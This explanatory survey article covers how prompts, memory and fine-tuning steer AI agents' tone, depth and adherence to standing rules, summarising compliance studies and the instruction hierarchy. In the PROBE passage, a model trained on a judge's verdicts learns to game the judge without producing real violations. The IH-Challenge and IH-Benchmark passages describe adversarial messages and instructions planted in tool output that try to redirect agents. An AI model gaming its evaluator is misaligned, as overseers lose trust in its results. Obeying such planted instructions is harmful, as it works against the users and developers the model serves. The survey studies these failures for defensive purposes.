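# Prompts, memory and fine-tuning as ways to shape the tone and depth of AI agents, and how reliably each keeps them within limits

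## What prompts, memory and fine-tuning change in an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs repeatedly, with access to tools, until it finishes a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only produces text. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, sends it text and checks whether the output contains a tool request, such as to search the web, open a file, run a command or issue a refund. If so, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers once and stops, a coding agent can repeat this loop many times before anyone looks at the result. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) recorded 1,650 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code,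 with a median of 14 turns and a maximum of 81.

People who build agents have three main ways to influence how an agent speaks, how thoroughly it works and what it must leave alone. They can write instructions in a prompt, let the system store material in memory and retrieve it later, or fine-tune the model. A method can be very good at changing what the agent usually does but bad at keeping it within a limit every time.

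### What the output depends on

Everything the model receives in one call makes up its context. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the context the model computes a probability for each token that could come next; the software running it draws one, adds it to the end and repeats. So an agent's output is a random draw, and the same request can lead to different behaviour on two occasions. It is useful to split the context into four parts and write the distribution of outputs as

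p_θ(y | s, m, h, x)

Here y is the output, whether a reply or a tool call, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The letters after the bar are the context: s for standing instructions, m for memories retrieved from earlier work, h for the history of the current session, including tool results, and x for the current request. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides the context in much the same way, but lists tool descriptions and the current state of the user and the world separately. Tool descriptions are part of s here, since a developer writes them.

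| Method | Term it changes | Where the change comes from | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | s | A developer or operator writes text | Delete the text |
| Memory | m | The system stores and retrieves material | Delete the entry, or stop retrieving it |
| Fine-tuning | θ | Further training adjusts the weights | Restore the old weights, or train again |

A prompt or a memory acts directly only while its text is in the context. Fine-tuning (further training on examples, preferences or rewards) needs no text in the context to take effect. It also affects more than the table shows, because θ determines how the model responds to every possible s, m, h and x. For example, the same system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed ahead of the conversation) may have quite a different effect on a retrained model.

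Nothing in the formula gives s precedence over x. The model receives all four parts as one sequence of tokens separated by markers, and it favours the developer's instructions over the user's only as far as training has taught it to. Researchers call this ordering the instruction hierarchy. None of the three methods can rule out an action completely, because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. Writing "never delete files" in the prompt, storing a note about it or training on it can make a deletion very unlikely, but preventing it entirely takes something outside the model, such as a harness that refuses the command.

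The distinction between s and m here depends on authorship. People write prompts, and the system accumulates memories. An agent context file, such as an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that developers keep in a code repository and the harness loads at the start of a session, is therefore a prompt. A NOTES.md file that the agent writes as it works, and reopens after its context has filled up and restarted, is memory. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, instead describe context files as a developer-authored form of "procedural memory", which makes sense if what matters is that the text persists between sessions. Authorship is used here for a practical reason: somebody chose the words of a prompt and can review them, whereas a memory store can fill up with material that nobody has read. Some cases are hard to classify under either definition, such as an agent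 that edits its own context file, or a harness that replaces old parts of h with a summary the model has written (engineers call this compaction).

### Tone, depth and persona

Suppose someone asks an agent that looks after a company's servers, "Did last night's backup work?" It could answer, "No. It failed at 02:14 because the disk was full," or "Bad news, I'm afraid! Last night's backup ran out of disk space at 02:14, so it didn't finish." Both answers give the same facts, but they differ in tone, meaning their warmth, formality, humour and choice of words.

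A third answer keeps the dry tone of the first but has more depth: "No. It failed at 02:14 because the disk was full. Old logs take up 61 of its 80 gigabytes. The last complete backup is Monday's, and a test restore of it worked." Some of that depth shows in the length and detail, but most of it is the work the agent did to measure the folders, find Monday's backup and try restoring it. An agent can also write at length without checking anything, so word count alone is a poor measure of depth.

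In practice, tone and depth are hard to keep apart. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,460 tasks to test whether an agent acts in line with its assigned character. Its human reviewers had to put numbers on words for tone and depth, and took "terse" to mean 20 words or fewer. They also watched for traits that look separate but change together, such as emoji use, formality and verbosity. Asking an agent to be friendlier may well make it wordier too.

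An agent's persona is the character it takes on, whether from a prompt or from training. An agent can sound like its persona without acting like it. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent with a vegan persona, which might write convincingly in character but still order meat for dinner. Their tasks never mention the trait being tested, which appears only once among hundreds of other details in the persona's profile. They score the agent on what it chooses.

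### Tendencies and constraints

"Keep your answers short" describes a tendency, so one long answer in twenty matters little. "Never delete a file without asking" is a constraint, a limit the agent is meant to keep every time, and a single breach may be what the rule was meant to prevent. Researchers usually report the same measure for both, the compliance rate, or the share of applicable cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

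*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes success from reliability. Let r_j equal 1 if run j of a task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Success is Pr(r_1 = 1), the probability that a single run succeeds. Reliability is Pr(r_1 = 1, …, r_n = 1), the probability that all n runs succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives this second probability as p^n when the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

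The same formula works for steps within one job. If an agent keeps a rule in 99% of steps, its chance of finishing a 50-step job without a breach is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 8%. To finish 95% of such jobs without a breach, the agent needs to keep the rule in about 99.9% of steps. A 99% rate would be superb for a rule about tone, but for a rule that keeps files safe it means a breach in about two jobs in five.

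The share of functions that follow a rule can be very different from the share of sessions that follow it throughout. McMillan's context file told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. In the 690 sessions whose tasks called for many functions, about 62% of the functions carried the comment, but the published counts imply that at most 16 sessions had it on every function. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same rule and counted a session as compliant only if every function complied. This is the right way to score a constraint, but the resulting percentages can't be compared with a rate per function.

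An agent that completes 30 test runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate v well above zero. The usual upper limit on v is the rate at which 30 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − v)^30 = 0.05 gives v ≈ 0.095, so the test rules out only rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. An agent with a 9.5% violation rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing the next 50 runs without a violation. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

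A record with no failures can even look more certain than one with a few. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every observed run succeeds, or every one fails, the standard error estimated from those runs is exactly zero, though the true probability need not be exactly one or zero. This problem is common in small tests of rare events. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planted a recommendation for an invented software package in small repositories to see whether coding agents would add it. None did in 15 runs with a rules file or in 15 runs without one. By the calculation above, the true rate in either condition could be as high as 18%. Dhuri drew no conclusion, having decided in advance not to do so from fewer than 20 observations.

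This arithmetic assumes that the probability is the same at every step and that no step's outcome affects another's. Agents violate these assumptions in more than one direction.

Tasks differ in difficulty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) put models through 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the model would pass all 20 attempts on about one task in 48,000. It did so on 46.89% of tasks, because it could do some tasks almost every time and others only sometimes or never. Tests of personas show a similar but weaker pattern. Huang and colleagues ran 140 scenarios in four settings (a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application), and GPT-6 Astra stayed in character in 80.0% to 89.3% of them, depending on the setting. If results in the four settings were independent, it would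 have stayed in character in all four in about 52% of scenarios, but it did so in 64.3%.

Within a session, an early lapse can cause trouble by staying in the context for every later step, because each output joins h, the history that shapes the next output. McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote. The decline was uneven and varied considerably by task, and it needs replication because McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still complied 55.0% of the time after that, so it had not simply dropped the rule. McMillan leaves the mechanism open, but compliance rates from short sessions may overstate how well an agent will comply in long ones.

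Thirty runs of one task with one wording are less informative than 30 varied runs. Tsuchida and colleagues warn that their 86 tasks come from only 10 repositories, which may make their statistical tests too optimistic. The 9.5% limit is the best case and applies only if the test runs are independent and resemble the situations the agent will meet in use.

### Three traps in measuring adherence

A high compliance rate says little about a rule unless someone has also measured what the agent does without it. McMillan's baseline is about as clean as they come. With no context file, none of 524 functions carried the comment; with the matching file, 67.7% did. Nearly all of that compliance must come from the file, since no programmer writes that comment by habit. (Tsuchida and colleagues ran no sessions without the rule, but McMillan's zeros make it unlikely that this matters for theirs.)

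Most rules worth writing are less artificial, and what agents do without them can account for the whole result. Dhuri checked whether a one-page rules file reduced certain kinds of bug in agents' code. The checkers flagged 31 places, but a reading of the code showed that all 31 were false alarms. The agents had written no real bugs of those kinds, with or without the file. A test done only with the file would have shown a perfect record, and the file might have been given the credit. Similarly, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that attempts to steer agents barely changed how often they followed open-source projects' rules about verifying a contribution.

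Measuring a change in an agent's tendencies also requires a baseline. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared each steered behaviour with the same model's unsteered runs on the same 86 everyday tasks. For each kind of behaviour, it chose as the target whatever the model did least often unprompted. This left plenty of room for a shift to show, but it also means the results concern behaviour that was unusual for the model. An instruction to do slightly more of what a model already does might have a much weaker visible effect.

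Voria and colleagues checked 2,053 instructions from real context files against the code changes that agents made while those files were in force. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few individual instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every change checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some changes but not others. If every instruction were followed 60% of the time, a developer could rely on none of them. With this split, it is worth finding out which instructions agents never follow and enforcing those some other way.

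The split is probably real, but its exact size is somewhat doubtful. Part of it comes from limited evidence. Half the rules had three relevant changes or fewer, and 540 had just one, which forces a score of 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five relevant changes, 86.2% were still at one extreme. The checking scripts are a bigger concern. A language model wrote them, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 94, only 67 did what the instruction said. The most common fault was treating an example in the rule as the rule itself, so that nearly everything failed. Many other scripts report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out changes that touched no relevant type of file, but some irrelevant changes may remain. Both faults push a rule's score towards 0% or 100%.

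The remaining trap is asking a language model to judge compliance when a program could check it. Model judges are convenient because they accept any rule in plain words. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two approaches on 120 tasks in desktop software. A hard-coded check of the application's final state agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, while a model judge working from screenshots and the record of actions agreed on 95. Some failed runs look fine on screen, and the judge has only part of the evidence.

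*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to decide whether a flight-booking agent had broken four of its rules. Two human annotators, who agreed with each other almost perfectly, labelled 208 cases, and the judge matched their consensus on 39.6%. One rule required explicit confirmation before the agent changed a booking, and every violation of it that the judge flagged in that sample was a false alarm. The judge's verdicts also served as the reward for training a second model to provoke violations. In one version of that training, the second model learned to set off the judge without provoking real breaches of the confirmation rule. Flagged breaches rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check on the logged record confirmed none of them.

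Mechanical checks can be wrong, as the scripts in Voria and colleagues' study show, but anyone can read a script and find the error. They are the better choice when the evidence is a file, a log or an order. Huang and colleagues made 78.5% of their checks mechanical and used the judge only for free-text dialogue. Tone mostly needs a judge too, because a program can count words or exclamation marks, but a human or a model has to read a reply to decide whether it is warm. The precautions matter for these judgements. *AgentHabit* withheld the system prompts from its judge, so that the judge could not see which behaviour an instruction had asked for, and had it label every run three times. The baseline for each behaviour therefore rests on 774 labels but only 258 runs.

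## Setting tone and depth with a prompt

The quickest way to change how an agent writes is to add instructions to its system prompt, such as "use plain words", "put the answer first" or "don't apologise". A developer can also assign a role, show the agent sample answers or set a length. Some vendors offer settings outside the prompt that control answer length or how much the model reasons before answering. Any of these can shift an agent's usual behaviour, but they vary in strength, and some change things the developer didn't mention.

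### Direct instructions and the model's defaults

Current models follow simple instructions about form well. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark of constraints that apply to particular parts of a document, found that every frontier model scored near the maximum on document structure, the number of emoji and required content. Scores varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and the use of capitals. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 1.5% per step and the score of the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 5.5%, so a long style guide is riskier with a small model.

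Wording also affects how well a model follows instructions, at least for small models. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five phrasings of the same constraints on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and output formats. The strict accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% depending on the phrasing.

Instructions work less reliably when they conflict with a model's training. Vendors train models to be helpful, articulate and well informed, and a prompt that describes a different character doesn't remove those traits. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a model told to play a six-year-old child still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of school maths problems right while playing a student who was bad at maths.

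The effect is limited because an instruction changes only the context. The weights still favour the usual answer, and the output depends on whether the instruction pushes hard enough in the other direction. Dong and colleagues found a way to adjust the push. For each token that could come next, a model computes a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of logits:

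p_α = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

Here z_sys are the logits under the developer's prompt and z_def are those under the default. Their difference is what the developer's prompt contributed. The parameter α, which Dong and colleagues call system prompt strength, sets how much of that contribution to add again. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary prompting, and at α = 1 the prompt's contribution counts twice.

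Suppose that only two words could come next in the child's answer about iron: "1,538" or "super", as in "super hot". With some invented logits, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Prompt and strength | Logit of "1,538" | Logit of "super" | Probability of "1,538" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Child prompt, α = 0 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Child prompt, α = 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Child prompt, α = 2 | −1 | 4 | 0.7% |

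An instruction can change the probabilities a lot without changing the output. Even at α = 0, the child prompt cuts the odds of "1,538" from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. But "1,538" is still the more likely word, so software that always picks the most likely token, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments, would give the same answer under both prompts.

Setting α = 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on IFEval by 8.5 points, from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points, and at α = 2 all four did worse than with ordinary prompting. Formatting instructions rarely conflict with a model's defaults, so amplifying them helps less. Too much amplification probably also makes the text less coherent.

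The biggest gain came when the instruction did conflict with the defaults, in a test of whether an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions, would refuse everything else. For this test, Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing the behaviour they wanted to suppress, an "overly helpful" assistant that answers every question. At α = 3, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of off-topic requests rose from 17.9% to 62.8%, and it still accepted 96.2% of on-topic ones. This is a large change in tendency but a poor constraint, because the model still failed to refuse more than a third of off-topic requests and refused only 4.8% of those designed to trick it into answering. With the ordinary default prompt at α = 2, it refused 80.7% of off-topic requests but accepted only 43.9% of the requests it was supposed to answer.

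The method roughly doubles the computation and needs the model's logits, so Dong and colleagues tested it only on open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Frontier models may well follow such prompts better without help. But the same arithmetic applies to them, which suggests that instructions may be unreliable when they ask a model to be less helpful, knowledgeable or fluent than usual.

When a tone is hard to describe, a developer can put a few sample answers in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. The samples also add evidence to the context, and more evidence usually produces a bigger shift. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 on a scale of how far a persona moved its answers when the prompt contained one statement about the persona's views, and 0.85 when it contained five. This evidence is indirect because the statements were not sample answers.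 Unlike descriptions, samples may also lead the model to copy their length, layout or subject matter along with their tone.

### What a role changes besides tone

A role prompt such as "You are a senior engineer" affects an answer's tone, but also its content and which other instructions the model follows. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected conversations in which real users had given a chatbot a role and a substantial task, and made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. In one pair, both versions asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, but only one included the words "as a data scientist".

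Both versions had the same added constraints, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked whether the model met these constraints, and a judge model scored the rest against checklists that did not mention the role. There were about 2,680 conversations per model, and a simulated user continued each one for up to five turns. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, when the request included a role.

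| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Factual support | Strict instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
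| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

Expert depth means going beyond a generic explanation to priorities, trade-offs and awkward cases. The sepsis answer described a standard prediction pipeline until the role was added, when it warned that giving a lot of fluid, the normal treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Procedure means that a plan, table or piece of code is complete enough to use. Most models improved on both measures, and the gains remained after adjusting for answer length.

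How much a role helps depends on the model. Qwen models gained the most depth, but the main judge was also a Qwen model and might have favoured its own family's style. Judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic marked 200 of the pairs and agreed that depth and procedure improved, so the improvement is probably real even if its measured size is wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the role did not increase depth and made procedure worse.

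The loss in instruction following is the most solid result, because it appeared in all eight models and did not depend on a judge's opinion. GPT-5.4 met every constraint in 78.4% of cases without a role and in 58.3% with one. Compliance fell more for constraints on the answer's content than for those on its outer format. The cause remains unclear. Adjusting for length made almost no difference, even though longer answers give a model more chances to break a rule.

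Factual support fell much less. Ji and colleagues counted specifics, such as statistics, institutions and citations, that nothing in the conversation supported, but did not check whether they were false. The average change was small and disappeared after they adjusted for length. The role made answers more elaborate, and more elaborate answers contained more unsupported details.

These users put the role in their own request, next to the constraints. A role in the system prompt might interfere less, but a developer who adds a role to set the tone should still retest the agent's other rules.

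### The story around the task

A persona may also have less influence than the task description. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) uses three text games in which an agent investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computer systems or a diamond theft in a mansion. The games share a structure of four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving. Three models played each game with ten personas, which described learning styles such as careful reading or a preference for conversation. Each combination of game, model and persona covered seven scenarios three times, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

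The researchers found that the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer fault and tested most in the theft, much as doctors, technicians and detectives do in the kind of text that models learn from. Following these patterns often didn't help. In the outbreak game, for example, agents that talked more tended to do worse for two of the three models.

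The ratio of 5 to 31 is specific to this experiment, since it depends on how much the stories and personas differ, and learning styles are fairly subtle personas. The models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, are no longer current. The computer game had five characters and the others had seven, which may partly explain its low rate of talking, but not its high rate of reading, since it had no more documents than the others. Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but the personas' effects carried over poorly between games. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them correctly in another 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

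The personas that did carry over tended to describe concrete behaviour. One "prefers learning through conversation", and agents given it talked more than average in all three games. When Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms, including "collaborative epistemic exchange", the correlation between its agents' behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The rewrite is also much harder to read, so abstraction may not be the only cause. But a similar change to a second persona cut its correlation from 0.86 to 0.37. These results favour instructions like "read the error log before changing anything" over "be thorough" for setting how deeply an agent works.

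Even direct orders only partly overrode the story's effect. When GPT-4o was instructed in the prompt to devote at least 60% of its actions to one kind, that kind became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game, but an order to run more tests made no difference in the theft game. The share of actions of the requested kind still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

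### Asking for a length

Length is the easiest part of depth to measure. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives the error as a fraction of the target:

LD = (L_output − L_target) / L_target

If a prompt asks for 100 words, an 80-word answer has a length deviation (LD) of −0.2 and a 120-word answer has an LD of +0.2. The paper also converts deviations into a score out of 100. For an exact target, the 80-word answer scores 37 and the 120-word answer scores 67, so the formula penalises short answers more. A developer whose text has to fit on a phone screen would want it to penalise long answers more, and for an upper limit the paper does give any shorter answer full marks.

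Tests from 2025 found models unreliable at meeting requested lengths. *LIFEBench* (2025) reported that they often fell well short of long targets. *BeLLMan* (2025) requested summaries of 100 research papers at lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. The larger models in each family generally came closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest overall. For Gemma-3 27B, "summarize in exactly N words" worked best of the three wordings tested.

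Newer tests show errors in both directions. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with limits from 50 to 1,000 words. At every limit, every model's average answer was shorter than allowed. With a 50-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 words and Grok 4 averaged 36. With a 200-word limit, they averaged 190 and 107. These are averages over 140 answers, so they don't show how often a model kept to the limit. An average of 49 could easily include answers of more than 50 words.

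*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) counted how often 20 models exceeded a word limit. It gave them a packet of ten to twelve documents, asked for a military planning brief of no more than 3,000 words, and warned that the graders would not see anything beyond that. The counts add up to 289 overlong briefs out of 660, or 44%. Thirteen of the models exceeded the limit at least once. Claude Opus 5 did so in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 30, averaging 5,239 words, or 75% over the limit. GPT-6 Astra kept to the limit in all 50 of its briefs. Fifty runs without a violation would normally be consistent with a violation rate of up to nearly 6%, but Astra's longest brief was almost 500 words under the limit, so an overrun on similar tasks looks unlikely.

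The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with how much the models would have written without a limit. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's models averaged 181 to 441 words without one, so a limit of 1,000 was generous. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test, the prompt included instructions to write twelve sections and be thorough. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit and 2,333 with one, a cut of about two-thirds.

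A generous limit can even make answers longer. Under the 1,000-word limit, all eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit. In the planning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,090 words with the 3,000-word limit and under 1,800 without it. The limit seems to act partly as a suggested length, so a developer who adds a high one as a precaution may pay for longer answers.

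Models have no built-in word counter, and they misjudge the length of what they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had three small open models estimate the length of their own text, and the error grew as the text got longer. Some growth is expected because the paper measured absolute error. Llama-3.1-8B was better at counting words than tokens, and also better at keeping to limits in words. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) likewise lists limits in characters or sentences among the strategies that work badly for GPT-5, along with minimum word counts. A limit in words is the safest to ask for, and the harness can count the words if the limit matters.

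Shortening an answer removes content. Without the length limit, 18 of the 20 models in the planning test covered more of what the expert graders wanted, with an average gain of 0.098 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much and gained 0.078, so most of its extra text added little.

### Effort settings and the user's own tone

A reasoning-effort setting controls how much working a model does before its visible answer. A verbosity setting, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, controls the length of the answer itself. Raising the effort may also lengthen the answer, but much more in some models than in others. In the planning test, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning grew from 24 tokens at low effort to 3,533 at high effort, but its briefs became only 5% longer and its score hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5's briefs became 47% longer, and its score rose from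 0.338 to 0.417, the largest change among the five models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried at different settings. The models were given all the documents and no tools, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent on high effort searches more widely or checks more of its work.

The way users phrase their requests, which the developer doesn't control, also affects the length of answers. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put 570 multiple-choice questions to four models in seven tones, from flattering to threatening. Depending on the model, the tone with the shortest answers used 13% to 44% fewer output tokens than the tone with the longest. GPT-4o averaged 291 tokens for flattering requests and 223 for rude ones. Vendors charge for output tokens, so the cost varied too. Accuracy varied by no more than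 3 percentage points.

Much of this may not be due to tone, because the rude and neutral versions also limited the length of the answer. The rude one included the instruction not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one requested a single letter. The three courteous versions had no length instruction, and the difference between them was only about 1% to 12%, though they were also close to one another in tone. Rudeness didn't reliably save money either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more for the rude version than for the neutral one.

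## How often agents follow standing written rules

A standing rule, such as "never commit passwords" or "run the tests before finishing", applies to every task until someone removes it, whereas a length limit usually applies to one answer. Developers write standing rules in a system prompt or, for coding agents, in a context file. Where a rule ends up in the model's context matters because vendors train models to prioritize some sources over others.

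### How a rule reaches the model

The harness builds the context as a series of messages, each with a role such as system, developer, user or tool. A company with its own agent can put its rules in the system or developer message, while people who use a ready-made coding agent mostly rely on context files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two harnesses deliver these files. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md in a user message just after the system prompt, with a notice that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without that notice. The model sees the project's code only as tool output, after the agent opens a file.

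A rule in a context file ranks no higher by role than the user's request, even if the project's maintainers wrote it for everyone.

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. They put system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last, partly so that a hidden instruction in a web page could not redirect an agent. They trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflict, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

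Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a precise form. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the system message. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if some response is in both sets, and B_i = B_{i−1} if none is.

Suppose the system message requires English. If the user asks for a bulleted list, a list in English satisfies both instructions, so the model should write one. If the user asks for French, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's instruction. If the user asks for a bulleted list in French, the model would ignore the whole request under a literal reading of the formula, although a sensible model would still write the list in English.

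The formula describes what the model should do, and training only makes that more likely. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI paired higher-ranking rules with programs that check whether a response follows them. One rule required the output to be valid JSON, a data format. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages to make the model being trained break the rule, then tested and revised them. The model being trained earned a reward when its response passed the check. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not do well by refusing everything.

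This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It improved from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. A score for how well the model's response style suited users fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

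### How well the ranking holds

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models' performance on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and that explaining in the prompt which instructions take priority helped little.

More recent results depend heavily on the model. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, the user tried to get around a system rule, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt forbade the word "example". In others, a tool's output contained an instruction the user had never given. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system's rules over the user's requests in 84.6% of cases, and the user's wishes over a tool's output in 69.6%.

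Even the best configuration failed in about one in 45 conflicts, though ordinary work should contain far fewer conflicts than a benchmark made of them. Compliance also depended on the kind of limit. When the user challenged the system prompt, average compliance was lowest for restrictions on which tools the agent could call. When the challenge came from a tool's output, several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring instructions to change the language or facts of a response. For example, an agent might refuse an instruction on a web page to buy something, but follow one to switch to French.

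In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) placed contradictory rules in different parts of a coding agent's context and recorded which one it followed. Across 916 runs with nine older models, system prompts, project context files and user requests tied for the highest average rank, although the official ranking puts the system prompt alone in first place. Rules in the descriptions of tools and of skills (reusable procedures) ranked lower. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, and the order differed for three of the nine models, so the tie may not hold elsewhere. Still, a developer can't assume that a rule in the system prompt will override a user's request.

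### One rule in four wordings

Agents also break rules that nothing contradicts. In November 2026, Tsuchida and colleagues tested how much the wording matters, using the rule that every Python function an agent adds or changes must carry a particular comment. They added the rule as the last line of real projects' context files, in four versions:

- direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify;
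- explained: the same, because an audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched;
- conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment;
- prohibitive: never add or modify a function without the comment.

Each of four agent-model pairs did 86 tasks three times with each version, for 4,128 sessions in total. The researchers excluded 284 sessions in which the agent changed no function. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every function complied, averaged over tasks.

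| Harness and model | Direct | Explained | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The conditional version did worse than the direct and explained versions for every pair except the one with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent must first judge whether the condition applies and may overlook the rule at that point. But the direct version has the same condition, since it also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies. The experiment tested only one sentence per style, so some other difference between the sentences may explain the result.

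Giving a reason for the rule made no difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points with Sonnet 5 and tripled it with gpt-oss-120b. A project whose contributors use different agents therefore can't tune the wording for all of them. Direct wording is the safest choice for the two Claude models, but even with it, Opus 5 missed at least one comment in more than a fifth of sessions.

Sonnet 5's very low score for "never" is weak evidence against prohibitions in general, because that rule was a double negative that still required the agent to add something. In *Harness-IF*, rules that banned an action or set a maximum failed 20.8% of the time, slightly less than rules that required an action or set a minimum (23.8%).

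The two open-weight models stayed under 21% with every wording. They ran only in qwen-code, which may present the context file to the model differently than Claude Code does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

### File layout and the task

McMillan found no detectable effect from keeping the context file short, putting the important rules at the top or avoiding contradictions, all of which developers are often advised to do. The finding comes from the 1,650 sessions described earlier, which used a similar comment rule.

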